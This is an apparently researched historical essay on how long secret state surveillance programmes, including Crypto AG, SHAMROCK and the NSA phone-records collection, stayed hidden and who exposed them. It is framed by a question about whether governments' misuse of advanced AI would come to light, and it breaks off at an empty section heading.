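# How secret state surveillance and cyber programmes came to light, and how long it took

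## What counts as exposure, and how the delay is measured

States spy on communications mainly by intercepting messages in transit and by breaking into the devices that send or store them. Both methods work best while the target suspects nothing, so governments hide such programmes from rivals and, in practice, from most of their own citizens, legislators and officials too. Under a programme codenamed SHAMROCK, American agencies collected international telegrams for three decades before the public heard of it. Most of the programmes that the contractor Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 were much newer. How long spying stays secret and who exposes it are now also questions about artificial intelligence, since a few governments could end up controlling AI systems that make both kinds of spying easier.

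### Agencies, compartments and hacking terms

Four agencies recur in this history. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the United States, breaks the codes that protect them, and makes codes for the American government's own use. Garfinkel's *Museum Lifts Veil of Secrecy From Code-Making and Breaking* reports that the agency kept so quiet for its first forty years that employees joked its initials stood for "No Such Agency". The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources, and runs covert operations, in which the sponsoring government tries to hide its role. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the American federal police force and also hunts foreign spies inside the country. The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does roughly the same work for Britain as the NSA does for the United States,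 and the two share much of what they collect.

Officials classify information by the damage they think its release would do. The American levels are confidential, secret and top secret. To read a file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a work reason to see it. Agencies restrict the most sensitive programmes further by placing them in compartments, which are open only to named people. Someone with a top secret clearance can work for years down the corridor from a compartmented programme and never learn that it exists. An agency's headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people could expose a particular programme.

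An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Intruders who use one tend to leave traces, such as files on the victim's machine or connections to servers they control. In threat intelligence, companies and researchers collect these traces, describe the groups behind them and track those groups from victim to victim. Attribution is a judgement, with supporting evidence, about who is behind an operation. It is often the hardest part, because researchers may be confident that the same people broke into ten ministries but have little evidence of which government employed them.

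### Four dates that people run together

How long a programme stayed secret depends on which start and end dates are used, and accounts of the same programme often use different ones. The start is when the programme begins to operate. The first internal objection is when somebody who works on the programme, or near it, complains to a superior, a lawyer or the police. The public usually hears of this only much later, if at all. Exposure is when specific, substantially correct information about the programme first reaches the public. A vague rumour does not count, even if it is right. Confirmation comes later, when documents, a court or the government establish that the exposure was true. Delay runs from start to exposure unless another end point is named. An exposure route is the kind of person or process through which the programme became public.

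The public is also only one of several audiences. A rival state may discover a programme and keep quiet because it gains more from knowing the secret than from causing a scandal. A victim may notice that something is wrong with its equipment without knowing who is responsible. An overseer (a court, legislative committee, inspector or board with legal access to secret programmes) may learn of a programme early or be among the last to find out. The Swiss firm Crypto AG is a good case for measuring the delay because it involved all of these situations and its records are unusually full.

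### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only the intended receiver can read them. Boris Hagelin, an inventor who had supplied the US Army during the Second World War, built up the company in Switzerland, and it eventually sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. On 4 June 1970 the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for 25 million Swiss francs, and on 12 June it passed half the shares to the CIA. The agencies hid their ownership through a Liechtenstein law firm and unregistered shares. Both dates come from Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose writers advised the journalists who later broke the story.

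The owners had the machines weakened in a way that was hard to detect. A cipher machine combines the message with a long stream of characters that looks random. If the stream does not repeat for a very long time, an eavesdropper has no pattern to exploit. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a circuit could produce a stream that looked endless but repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Only friendly governments got machines without this weakness. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the Washington Post's investigation, reports that at times, including in the 1980s, Crypto AG's machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

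Most of the company's engineers knew nothing of the arrangement, and some were skilled enough that they kept finding the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger, the head of development, repaired the machines of several customers. The chief executive fired him in March 1977, when Syrian traffic suddenly became unreadable. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation all along and had left by choice. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that in 1977 the company's former head of development told the Swiss federal police that Crypto AG belonged to German and American intelligence organisations and built in flaws on their orders. The report presents the findings of an inquiry by the GPDel, the small delegation of the Swiss parliament that oversees the intelligence services.

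He was right on every point, but his objection had no effect. The police asked an army signals office for help. In 1979 the office advised obtaining a suspect machine abroad, and in March 1980, with that still pending, the police chief postponed a criminal investigation. The office obtained a machine from a neighbouring state in 1982 and concluded a year later that it could neither prove the allegation nor rule it out. The first recorded objection to an outside authority came seven years after the purchase, and the public was not told about it.

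Some customers also found signs that the machines were weak. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting employees that they could break one of the devices. In June 1979 the Argentine navy found a weakness in another and summoned the chief executive to Buenos Aires, where he offered a repair that the NSA had designed. After the Falklands War of 1982 Argentina again suspected its machines, and was right that they had helped Britain. The company's mathematician, who knew the secret, persuaded the Argentines that an older voice scrambler was at fault, and they went on buying. These governments had evidence that the machines were weak but not of who had weakened them. Investigators face much the same problem when they try to attribute a hacking attack. The Soviet Union and China suspected the firm's Western ties and never became customers.

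In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that his products were rigged. The arrest is weak evidence that a victim had found out by then, 22 years after the purchase of Crypto AG, although the Daily Herald reprint presents it as Iran finally acting on old suspicions. Crypto Museum lists the grounds for the arrest as spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, and notes that Iran never mentioned rigged equipment, then or later. Iran also resumed buying from the company almost immediately, which would be odd if it had just uncovered the operation. The CIA came to think that Iran had probably seized Bühler to trade him for an Iranian held in Switzerland.

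The arrest turned Bühler from a loyal salesman into a source. He came home in January 1993, lost his job two months later and started talking to journalists and former colleagues, including Frutiger. On 23 March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind Crypto AG. On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published a long article on the NSA's dealings with the company, supported by the minutes of a 1975 meeting that listed an NSA cryptographer among those present. Crypto AG issued a two-page denial. *Balto Sun Followup* (1995), a post on the Cypherpunks mailing list, quotes phrases from it, including "pure invention" and "old hearsay".

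On a strict reading, Crypto AG was exposed in March 1994, because Bühler's claim about the BND was specific and true. James Bamford's 1982 book doesn't count as an earlier exposure, because the letters it drew on, between Hagelin and his friend William Friedman, the NSA's chief cryptologist, cannot have described the purchase. Friedman died in 1969, before it took place. The 1995 article is the firmer date, since it had a document with names in it, while the 1994 broadcast relied mainly on the word of aggrieved former employees. Choosing 1995 over 1994 changes the delay by less than two years, and 25 years is a fair figure.

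### The quarter-century between exposure and confirmation

Press exposure of Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines settled very little. Der Spiegel (1996) quoted a former employee who said he had to clear his designs with the BND's cipher office. In January 2008, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier linked to an article that laid out the evidence but still wrote, "We don't know the truth here" (*NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines*). In *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020), he remarked that the rigging had long been known and that only the documents were new. Both remarks seem reasonable for their dates, since a well-informed reader in 2008 could believe the story but had no way to prove it.

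Some people in Bern could have revealed who owned the company. The Swiss foreign intelligence service learned this in autumn 1993, and from then on it collected technical details so that it could read the weakened machines' traffic itself. Meanwhile, the federal police were questioning Bühler and twenty other current and former staff and directors. The intelligence service told the police it had no indication that foreign agencies were behind the firm, and in May 1995 they closed the inquiry without having found the owners. The GPDel established that only the service's chief and one or two others within it knew at any given time.

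The overseer, the GPDel, also failed to uncover the operation, although it followed the police inquiry in 1994 and requested briefings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009. In 2007 it learned that many manufacturers built weaknesses into their products for American intelligence and its allies, but nobody mentioned Crypto AG. It received the official briefing on 25 November 2019, when reporters were already working on the story, and even then the intelligence chief described the matter as Cold War history.

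Other governments knew far more. The Americans had briefed Britain, and Sweden heard through its contacts in the company. France had tried to join the original purchase and could guess the rest. Several European services also learned how to read messages encrypted on the weakened machines. For decades, half a dozen governments knew enough to embarrass Washington, but none is known to have told the press.

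Confirmation came on 11 February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published findings from a 96-page history that the CIA had completed in 2004 and an oral history that German officials had compiled in 2008. Both agencies declined to comment, but American and German officials did not dispute the documents. The GPDel judged the CIA history authentic in its report that November, and in May 2021 the Swiss government, the Federal Council (2021), stated the joint American and German ownership as fact.

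| Date | What happened | Years after June 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Former head of development goes to the Swiss police | about 7 |
| March 1992 | Iran arrests Bühler | 21.8 |
| Autumn 1993 | Swiss foreign intelligence learns who the owners are | about 23 |
| March 1994 | Bühler names the BND on television | 23.8 |
| December 1995 | Baltimore Sun article | 25.5 |
| November 2019 | Official briefing of the parliamentary overseer | 49.5 |
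| February 2020 | Journalists publish from the agencies' histories | 49.7 |
| May 2021 | Swiss government states the ownership as fact | 51.0 |

The same programme therefore has a delay of 22, 25 or 50 years, depending on the question. The choice of start date also depends on the question. Hagelin and Friedman reached some kind of understanding in 1951 about which countries could buy the better machines, and the National Security Archive (2020) describes it as the foundation of the later purchase. The CIA put the restrictions into a written contract in November 1960. Counting from 1951 gives about 44 years to the Baltimore Sun and 69 to the agencies' histories, while counting from the contract gives 35 and 59. The purchase is the better start for measuring how long the ownership stayed secret, but measuring the secrecy of American influence over the machines requires an earlier one.

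The CIA kept the programme running until 2018, more than 22 years after the Baltimore Sun article exposed it. At least half a dozen countries had cancelled or suspended contracts amid the publicity of the 1990s, and the BND, frightened partly by the Bühler affair, had sold its half to the CIA. The Swiss parliament opened its formal inquiry two days after the 2020 publication. The gap between exposure and confirmation may matter as much as the delay before exposure, at least for anyone who hopes that publicity will restrain a government.

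### The question about AI

A frontier AI club is a small group of states and their companies that are allowed to build or use the most capable AI while rules restrict others. Misuse means using the club's AI in ways that the club's rules or its members' laws forbid. This could include mass surveillance of a member's own population or an unauthorised cyberattack.

Under this definition, neither secrecy nor harm to outsiders is misuse in itself. In the Crypto AG case, the GPDel concluded that Swiss law allowed the intelligence service to use a Swiss company together with a foreign agency to spy on other countries. It objected that successive defence ministers never heard of the operation, and that the service had no authority to put its own interests ahead of a criminal investigation. Governments that had paid for secure machines would presumably have called the spying itself misuse. The definition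 is also hard to apply in practice, because courts and legislatures often get to decide whether a secret programme was lawful only after somebody has exposed it.

The question is whether misuse by such a club would become known, how soon, and through whom. Misuse counts as known once it is exposed; confirmation is a separate event that may come much later. The Crypto AG operation was exposed after about 25 years, through former employees and the reporters who took them seriously.

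## Official inquiry: how the Church Committee found the NSA's telegram programme

On 27 January 1975 the United States Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, to investigate the country's intelligence agencies. The committee worked for fifteen months before issuing the first volume of its final report, *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), on 26 April 1976. By then it had told the public about SHAMROCK, a programme under which three telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since August 1945.

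Unlike reporters, an official inquiry can demand documents and question officials under oath, but it still has to know what to ask about. The Church Committee struggled with this when it investigated the NSA, and most of what helped it came from outside the committee.

### Exposures before the inquiry

Army intelligence started collecting information on civilian politics in the early 1960s, after the government had sent troops to deal with racial disturbances and enforce desegregation orders in the South (Quinn, 1995, *Summary of Church Committee Report*). In January 1970, Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, wrote in the *Washington Monthly* that the effort had grown to nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators watching political activity across the country. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights held hearings on the surveillance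 in 1971.

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight people calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole more than 1,000 documents. They posted copies to newspapers and members of Congress, and the *Washington Post* ran the first story on 24 March. One document, a routing slip, carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. This was the FBI's name for its covert campaigns to disrupt political groups, which began in August 1956 with the Communist Party and later spread to civil rights and antiwar organisations. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme at the end of April. The public learned what the word meant only in December 1973, after Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, sued for internal FBI documents and obtained them. The FBI never caught the burglars, and several of them came forward in 2014.

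A newspaper story about the CIA led directly to the Senate inquiry. On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the agency had run a massive illegal operation against the antiwar movement and kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. The CIA had started the programme, CHAOS, in August 1967 and closed it in March 1974. Hersh also briefly mentioned that the agency had inspected mail. Under a programme called HTLINGUAL, CIA officers had opened letters passing through New York from 1953 until February 1973. The NSA's in-house history, *The Time of Investigations, Part 1 of 2*, treats Hersh's article as the trigger for the Senate's investigation. The timing also helped, because Richard Nixon had resigned over the Watergate scandal four months earlier and many in Congress no longer trusted what the executive branch told them. President Gerald Ford tried to keep control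 by appointing his own commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, but the Senate went ahead with its inquiry.

None of these exposures concerned the NSA.

### Snider's search for a lead

*Unlucky SHAMROCK* is L. Britt Snider's first-hand account of the committee's NSA investigation. Snider, a 30-year-old lawyer who had worked on Ervin's Army inquiry, was assigned to it with a colleague, Peter Fenn. They began by asking Congress's research service for all public information about the agency, and received one paragraph from a government manual and a *Rolling Stone* article that was plainly wrong. The Senate committees that approved the NSA's funding each had only one staff member with the right clearance, and neither had heard of any NSA activity that might concern an overseer.

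Next they found a handful of retired NSA employees around Washington. The retirees were happy to talk, but their most serious complaints were about parking spaces and a few colleagues who had cheated on their hours. None reported knowing of any surveillance of Americans, though some may have known more than they said. Snider concluded that the agency was so compartmented that only the right person would know, and he could not work out who that was without even an organisation chart. But Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, later told him that many employees had been aware of SHAMROCK.

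The investigators also approached the NSA directly. Its director, Air Force General Lew Allen, received them politely and arranged weeks of briefings. They learned a good deal about the agency's mission but found nothing that seemed worth investigating. Snider attributed this partly to the agency's uncertainty about what to share and partly to his own ignorance of where to probe.

The lead finally came from the CIA's files. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then the CIA's director, had ordered employees to report any past activity that might have been improper. Their answers filled about 800 pages, which became known as the "family jewels", and in May 1975 the Rockefeller Commission passed a copy to the committee. Two passages mentioned the NSA. According to one, the CIA had provided the NSA with an office in New York for copying telegrams, and according to the other, it had asked the NSA to monitor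 the communications of certain Americans in the antiwar movement. Snider investigated the copying of telegrams, while Fenn looked into the monitoring of activists.

Even with a specific question to ask, Snider made no progress for almost three months. He asked the NSA about the New York office and heard nothing for weeks. In July he sent written questions signed by Church. The agency replied that the subject was so sensitive that it would brief only Church and John Tower, the senior Republican, but no one could arrange a meeting that both senators could attend.

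The wait ended in August, when a leak led the *New York Times* to report that the NSA had been eavesdropping on Americans' international communications. Snider believes the leak came from the committee, most likely from its staff, although the committee never proved who was responsible. After the story appeared, the NSA arranged a briefing to give its side. The official it sent confirmed that the agency had received most of the international telegrams leaving New York, but he could not say when or how the arrangement had begun, or who had approved it. He thought Tordella was probably the only living person who knew the whole story.

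Tordella had recently retired, and to Snider's surprise he agreed to talk. They met at Tordella's home in suburban Maryland on a Sunday afternoon in September and talked into the evening. Tordella explained how the programme had grown out of wartime censorship and admitted that the NSA had in a few cases used Americans' names to pick out their messages. When Snider asked whether reading Americans' telegrams was legal, Tordella answered, "You'll have to ask the lawyers." He worried most about the telegraph companies, fearing that publicity would embarrass them, invite lawsuits and discourage other firms from helping the government.

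### How SHAMROCK worked

The committee described the programme's history in a chapter of its final report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. During the Second World War, military censors had seen all international telegrams. On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two men to New York to keep part of that access. An official at the telegraph company ITT refused. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the scheme illegal. The Army's men then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president agreed, provided the Attorney General did not object. RCA wanted the same reassurance. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part, but Western Union and ITT had joined by the start of September and RCA by 9 October. The committee found no record that the Attorney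 General had approved the scheme beforehand.

The executives feared prosecution and the communications workers' union, which tended to report breaches of the rules. Fear of their own employees helped make the programme as broad as it became. The House of Representatives ran a separate investigation, described in the Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*. Sidney Sparks, a former RCA executive, testified that the Army had first proposed taking traffic only from selected lines. Sparks objected that with such special arrangements "everybody and his brother would know" what the company was doing. RCA instead gave the Army all its punched paper tapes, which held every customer's telegrams.

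RCA and ITT kept handing over nearly everything. Western Union, and later its successor Western Union International, supplied only some foreign traffic and had dropped out by 1972. For the first two decades, Army and NSA staff had to sort the telegrams by hand, and the volume of paper gave ordinary customers some protection. Then RCA moved to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's telegrams by computer, including for the names of particular Americans. In the last two or three years of the programme, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The committee thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

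The NSA's request for help copying the tapes also left a record of SHAMROCK in the CIA's files, which was later found through Schlesinger's order. The companies wanted the tapes back the same day, so couriers had to carry them from New York to the NSA's headquarters in Maryland and back. In 1966 Tordella asked the CIA for somewhere in New York to copy them, and the CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan under the cover of a television tape business. The CIA withdrew in August 1973 because its lawyers were uneasy about operating inside the United States.

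Schlesinger ended the programme on 15 May 1975. As Secretary of Defense, he had been briefed on it by Tordella in the summer of 1973. The committee saw a handwritten note by Allen, dated 12 May 1975, that recorded the decision as the Secretary's. The NSA's historian therefore appears to be wrong in crediting Allen, who supposedly decided in the early 1970s that SHAMROCK failed the "smell test". It is less clear why Schlesinger acted when he did. The official who briefed Snider said that the programme was not producing much and denied that the committee's interest was the reason. Another senior NSA official cited the low value of the telegrams and the growing risk of exposure. The risk of exposure is easy to believe as a reason, since the Rockefeller Commission had interviewed senior CIA officials about the New York office in March.

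### Why SHAMROCK lasted thirty years

Apart from the director and his deputy, only one manager at a time was responsible for SHAMROCK. The first served from 1952 to 1970, and his successor until the programme ended. Tordella recalled going years without hearing about it. The first manager met company officials only twice. Neither manager knew what the NSA did with the telegrams, and they said the couriers did not know either. The managers and couriers could have revealed that telegrams were being copied, but not that the NSA was searching the tapes for American protesters.

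The companies knew even less about the arrangement. In 1946 only two or three people in each had known of it, and by 1975 none of the companies could find a written agreement. Their witnesses were mostly middle managers who had inherited the practice, assumed that somebody had once approved it and let it continue. They had never asked whether the NSA was reading their American customers' telegrams. The companies had last sought an assurance against prosecution in 1949. Tordella believed that no president after Harry Truman had known of the programme.

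Some people at Western Union International did come across the programme. In February 1968 a vice-president noticed the NSA's microfilm machine on the transmission room floor and reported it to the company's president. Employees asked the courier what the machine was for, and he said that he worked for the Defense Department and did not know. Another executive remembered finding the machine in about 1965 and demanding a written request, after which, he said, the NSA took it away. The NSA's own papers do not support his account, and the company went on supplying the NSA with messages sent to one foreign country until company officials rediscovered the practice in 1972. There is no sign that any of them told anyone outside the company. Executives had a strong reason to keep quiet, because exposure would have hurt the company first.

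Congress had one early chance to examine the programme, in June 1948, when James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wanted a law that would make the companies' help legal. His office explained the problem to the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees. The Senate committee approved an amendment but let its chairman decide whether to send it to the floor. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed there, and the bill died. After that, nobody in Congress was responsible for asking about the programme. *Cold War III*, an internal NSA history, describes how a few trusted members on four committees reviewed intelligence budgets and never asked embarrassing questions about operations. Snider found that the NSA had never had an oversight relationship with Congress.

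### MINARET and a reservist's phone call

Fenn's half of the inquiry led to the watch lists. NSA analysts had long used lists of words and names to pick useful messages out of everything they intercepted, and most of the names were foreign. In the early 1960s other agencies began adding a few Americans, including people with dealings in Cuba. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA to find out whether foreign governments were influencing the peace and "Black Power" movements, and from then on Americans were added systematically. The NSA codenamed the programme MINARET in July 1969.

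About 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list over six years, and the FBI supplied some 950 of them. At the peak in early 1973, the watch lists held 600 Americans and 6,000 foreigners. Analysts picked up a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia, a message that mentioned a senator's wife, and messages about a peace concert. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports between 1969 and 1973, and had destroyed those from earlier years. The committee found no evidence that foreigners were controlling the protesters or giving them significant support.

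The NSA hid MINARET from other officials more carefully than its ordinary work. Its reports carried no serial number and no mention of the NSA, and it asked some recipients to destroy them or send them back within two weeks. Allen told the committee that the restrictions had significantly reduced the value of the intelligence. The NSA also considered which employees might talk. From 1970 it monitored telephone calls between the United States and South America for the federal drugs bureau, which supplied 450 American names. The NSA did not want to give those names to the young servicemen on short tours who staffed the listening station, so in 1972 it asked the CIA to do that part of the monitoring with career operators.

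A court case nearly exposed the watch list. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups in the name of national security. The following year, government officials learned that the NSA had intercepted messages of defendants in a criminal case, and prosecutors dropped the case rather than reveal how it had done so. Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, first heard of the programme this way. On 1 October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson told Allen that the watch list was of questionable legality. The NSA officially ended it that autumn, almost two years before the public learned of it.

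James Bamford, whose 1982 book on the NSA drew on the Friedman letters, gave the committee evidence that some of the eavesdropping had continued. In October 1974, as a law student and naval reservist, he spent two weeks at an NSA listening post in Puerto Rico. An operator he had been drinking with handed him some earphones, and he heard Americans talking. The next summer he read the NSA's claim that it had shut down its questionable operations a year and a half before, and knew it could not be right. As he tells it in The Intercept's *The NSA and Me* (2014), he telephoned the committee on 1 July 1975 and flew to Washington to testify the next morning. Staff then made a surprise visit to the post and found that the eavesdropping had never stopped. The committee's chapter does not name him, but it reports that the NSA went on monitoring some South American telephone links, for foreign intelligence,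 until 9 July 1975. Bamford was a temporary visitor whose career did not depend on the agency, much like the short-tour servicemen the NSA had worried about.

### Publishing over the president's objection

By October the committee knew most of the story but had not decided whether to make it public. Snider, who wrote the report on SHAMROCK, recommended leaving out the companies' names. He argued that they had helped out of patriotism and without pay, and that naming them would deter other firms from helping. Frederick Schwarz, the committee's chief counsel, thought the companies had owed their customers privacy and deserved exposure. He held the same view in Democracy Now!'s *Church Committee Counsel Frederick Schwarz on Corporate Involvement in Government Spying*, where he called the national security objection "silly" and said that governments mostly conceal such things because they are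 embarrassing.

The committee was also hesitating about public hearings. On 7 October Attorney General Edward Levi asked Church on Ford's behalf to postpone Allen's testimony, and the committee agreed. A rival investigation in the House probably changed its mind. Bella Abzug, a Democrat from New York, chaired a subcommittee that had begun investigating in August, prompted by a *New York Daily News* story of 22 July about federal agents reading embassies' cables. Her staff went to the telegraph companies instead of the NSA, and the administration apparently did not notice until 21 October, two days before her first hearing. Allen (1975) asked her in a letter to "avoid public disclosure of communications intelligence activities". He then visited her with other senior officials, and Levi came to the hearing room himself. Abzug held the hearing anyway, and within hours the Church Committee voted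 to hold public hearings of its own. The Committee on Government Operations, to which Abzug's subcommittee belonged, had an interest in telling the story this way, and Snider does not mention her part in the decision, but the order of events supports this account.

On 29 October Allen became the first NSA director to testify in public before a congressional committee. The administration let him discuss the watch list but not SHAMROCK. Ford telephoned Church and other members to ask them not to publish the SHAMROCK report, and a few days later Levi argued against publication in a closed session. After he left, senators asked why disclosure would matter when the programme was over, and why embarrassment to three companies should count as a national secret. They voted to publish, largely along party lines. On 6 November Church read Snider's report aloud, including the names of the companies.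 Writing more than two decades later, Snider knew of no other occasion when a congressional committee had voted to publish information that a president claimed was classified.

Some of the damage Snider had feared did occur. Customers sued the companies, and Abzug's subcommittee treated their executives harshly. Companies continued to cooperate with the intelligence agencies, though, and by Snider's account the main change was that lawyers became involved and the agreements were put in writing.

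The published report wrongly dated the start of SHAMROCK to 1947, because the NSA had assured the committee that it had examined all its documents on the programme, and those went back no further. In March 1976 the Defense Department said that a lower-level NSA employee had been holding a file on the programme, which showed that it began in August 1945. Nine more documents arrived from the National Archives a month later. Snider found the timing highly suspicious and wondered why anyone was still looking. The House report at least partly explains why. Abzug's staff had tracked down records in the Archives after their March hearings, and the Defense Department refused to let them see the papers but told the Church Committee about them. *Cold War III* describes her subcommittee as fading into irrelevance by the end, which seems unfair given what its staff found.

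### How much the committee discovered

| Programme | Start | Official end | Exposure | Delay in years | Made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 | April 1971 | March 1971 | 14.6 | Burglars, then the press |
| HTLINGUAL | 1953 | February 1973 | December 1974 | 21 to 22 | Hersh |
| CHAOS | August 1967 | March 1974 | December 1974 | 7.3 | Hersh |
| MINARET watch list | October 1967 | Autumn 1973 | August 1975 | 7.8 | Leak, apparently from the committee's staff |
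| SHAMROCK | August 1945 | May 1975 | August 1975 | 30 | Leak, apparently from the committee's staff |

Some of these dates are debatable. The delay for COINTELPRO is a little over 17 years if it counts as exposed only when Stern found out what the word meant. The delay for the watch list is 13 years if counted from about 1962, when the first Americans were on it. SHAMROCK was exposed a few weeks earlier if the *Daily News* story counts, though its headlines were about embassies and the FBI.

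The first three programmes in the table were publicly known before the committee met, though it added a great deal of detail about them. It has a much better claim to have discovered SHAMROCK and the watch list, since no newspaper had exposed the NSA before the committee started asking questions, and the leak to the *Times* apparently came from inside the committee.

The committee depended on luck and on other people. Without Hersh there would probably have been no inquiry in 1975, and without Schlesinger's order two years earlier Snider would have had no lead. The burglary and Pyle's article contributed less directly. They gave Congress reasons to distrust the agencies, and the Army inquiry gave Snider his first experience of this kind of work, but in his account the search for SHAMROCK did not depend on the burglary or the article. Even criminal investigators had trouble getting answers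 from the NSA. The Justice Department opened a secret inquiry into the agency after the Rockefeller report, and one of its lawyers complained that "one typically had to ask the right question to elicit the right answer".

The committee clearly outdid the press in confirming the programme. About three months passed between the August leak and Church's reading of the report, and the agency's own officials served as witnesses. In the Crypto AG case, getting from leak to confirmation took a quarter of a century. The committee's findings were also solid enough to act on, and Congress later created permanent intelligence committees and a surveillance court.

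According to the official dates, the agencies had shut down four of the five programmes before the public heard of them, so the exposure came too late to help most of the people under surveillance. In two cases, the agencies acted partly because officials feared that courts or investigators were about to find out. Only COINTELPRO was still running when the first papers came out, released by people who had broken into an FBI office to get them.

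## Standing overseers: what courts, committees and watchdogs knew before the public did

After the temporary Church Committee, Congress set up permanent oversight bodies. Officials have to report secret programmes to them, so in principle an inquiry no longer depends on a newspaper story or a lucky find in the CIA's files. The public gains less than it might, because overseers can usually repeat very little of what they learn.

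### What each overseer may see and say

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House of Representatives followed in 1977. The law requires agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", though a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Members must keep what they learn secret. The Senate committee can vote to publish a secret, and the full Senate decides if the president objects, but the Senate has never overruled a president this way. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor of Congress, so a senator who revealed a programme there would risk losing a committee seat but not going to prison.

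The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, on which eleven federal judges serve part-time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a judge in an ordinary case hears only the government's side and must find probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, gives the judges a smaller role. They review the rules for choosing foreign targets abroad and for handling and searching the communications collected once a year, but the agencies pick the targets. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect Americans' messages to and from those targets, and can search for them without a warrant. The court's orders are secret when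 issued, but the government often publishes redacted versions months later.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies. They can read almost any file and question staff, and they report to the agency's head and to Congress. The head can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but has to tell Congress. The agency largely controls how much of a finished report the public sees.

The inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the creation of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It began as an advisory body in the White House, and Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, according to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. It has five seats, and its members can review classified material. Agencies decide which parts of its reports to declassify.

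Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, set up in 2000, hears complaints from anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance. It can examine secret evidence without the complainant present. People who lose learn only that the tribunal made no determination in their favour, which could mean that nobody was watching them or that the surveillance was lawful. The tribunal first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015, in a case that relied on Snowden's disclosures. Because it relies on complaints, it is unlikely to discover a programme that nobody outside government suspects.

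### Seven years of approved phone records

The surveillance court first approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records on 24 May 2006. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA had been collecting them since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. At least fourteen judges between them renewed the order roughly every ninety days. Until August 2013, when the programme was already public, none of them wrote an opinion explaining how a law about records "relevant" to an investigation could cover nearly everyone's calls.

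USA Today had reported on an NSA database of phone calls two weeks before the first order. Two of the three companies it named denied taking part, and the paper withdrew its claims about them. The story was substantially right about the database, so a strict reader could date the exposure to 2006. The court's role and the legal interpretation behind it stayed secret for seven more years.

The judges allowed NSA staff to search the records only for phone numbers with a documented link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that an automated system had been checking new records every day against about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had "frequently and systemically violated" the safeguards, and for about six months he made it seek the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. His order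 became public in September 2013, four and a half years after he signed it.

The intelligence committees in Congress also received briefings, and the Justice Department wrote papers in 2009 and 2011 for other members to read in a secure room before they voted to renew the law. The House committee did not share the 2011 paper with other members. As a result, many representatives elected the previous autumn voted without seeing it.

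Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, believed officials had stretched the law but was not allowed to say how. On 26 May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, though almost nobody outside Congress could tell what he meant.

Wyden tried again at an open hearing on 12 March 2013, asking James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question a day earlier and afterwards gave him a chance to correct his answer, but Clapper let it stand. Committee members who had followed the briefings knew the answer was false, and none of them said so in public. Clapper apologised that summer, after Snowden had given the court's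 order to a newspaper.

Dozens of judges, legislators and cleared staff had therefore known of the programme for up to seven years without exposing it. The privacy board did not get its first full-time chairman until May 2013. In January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the collection was illegal. It also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

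### Section 94

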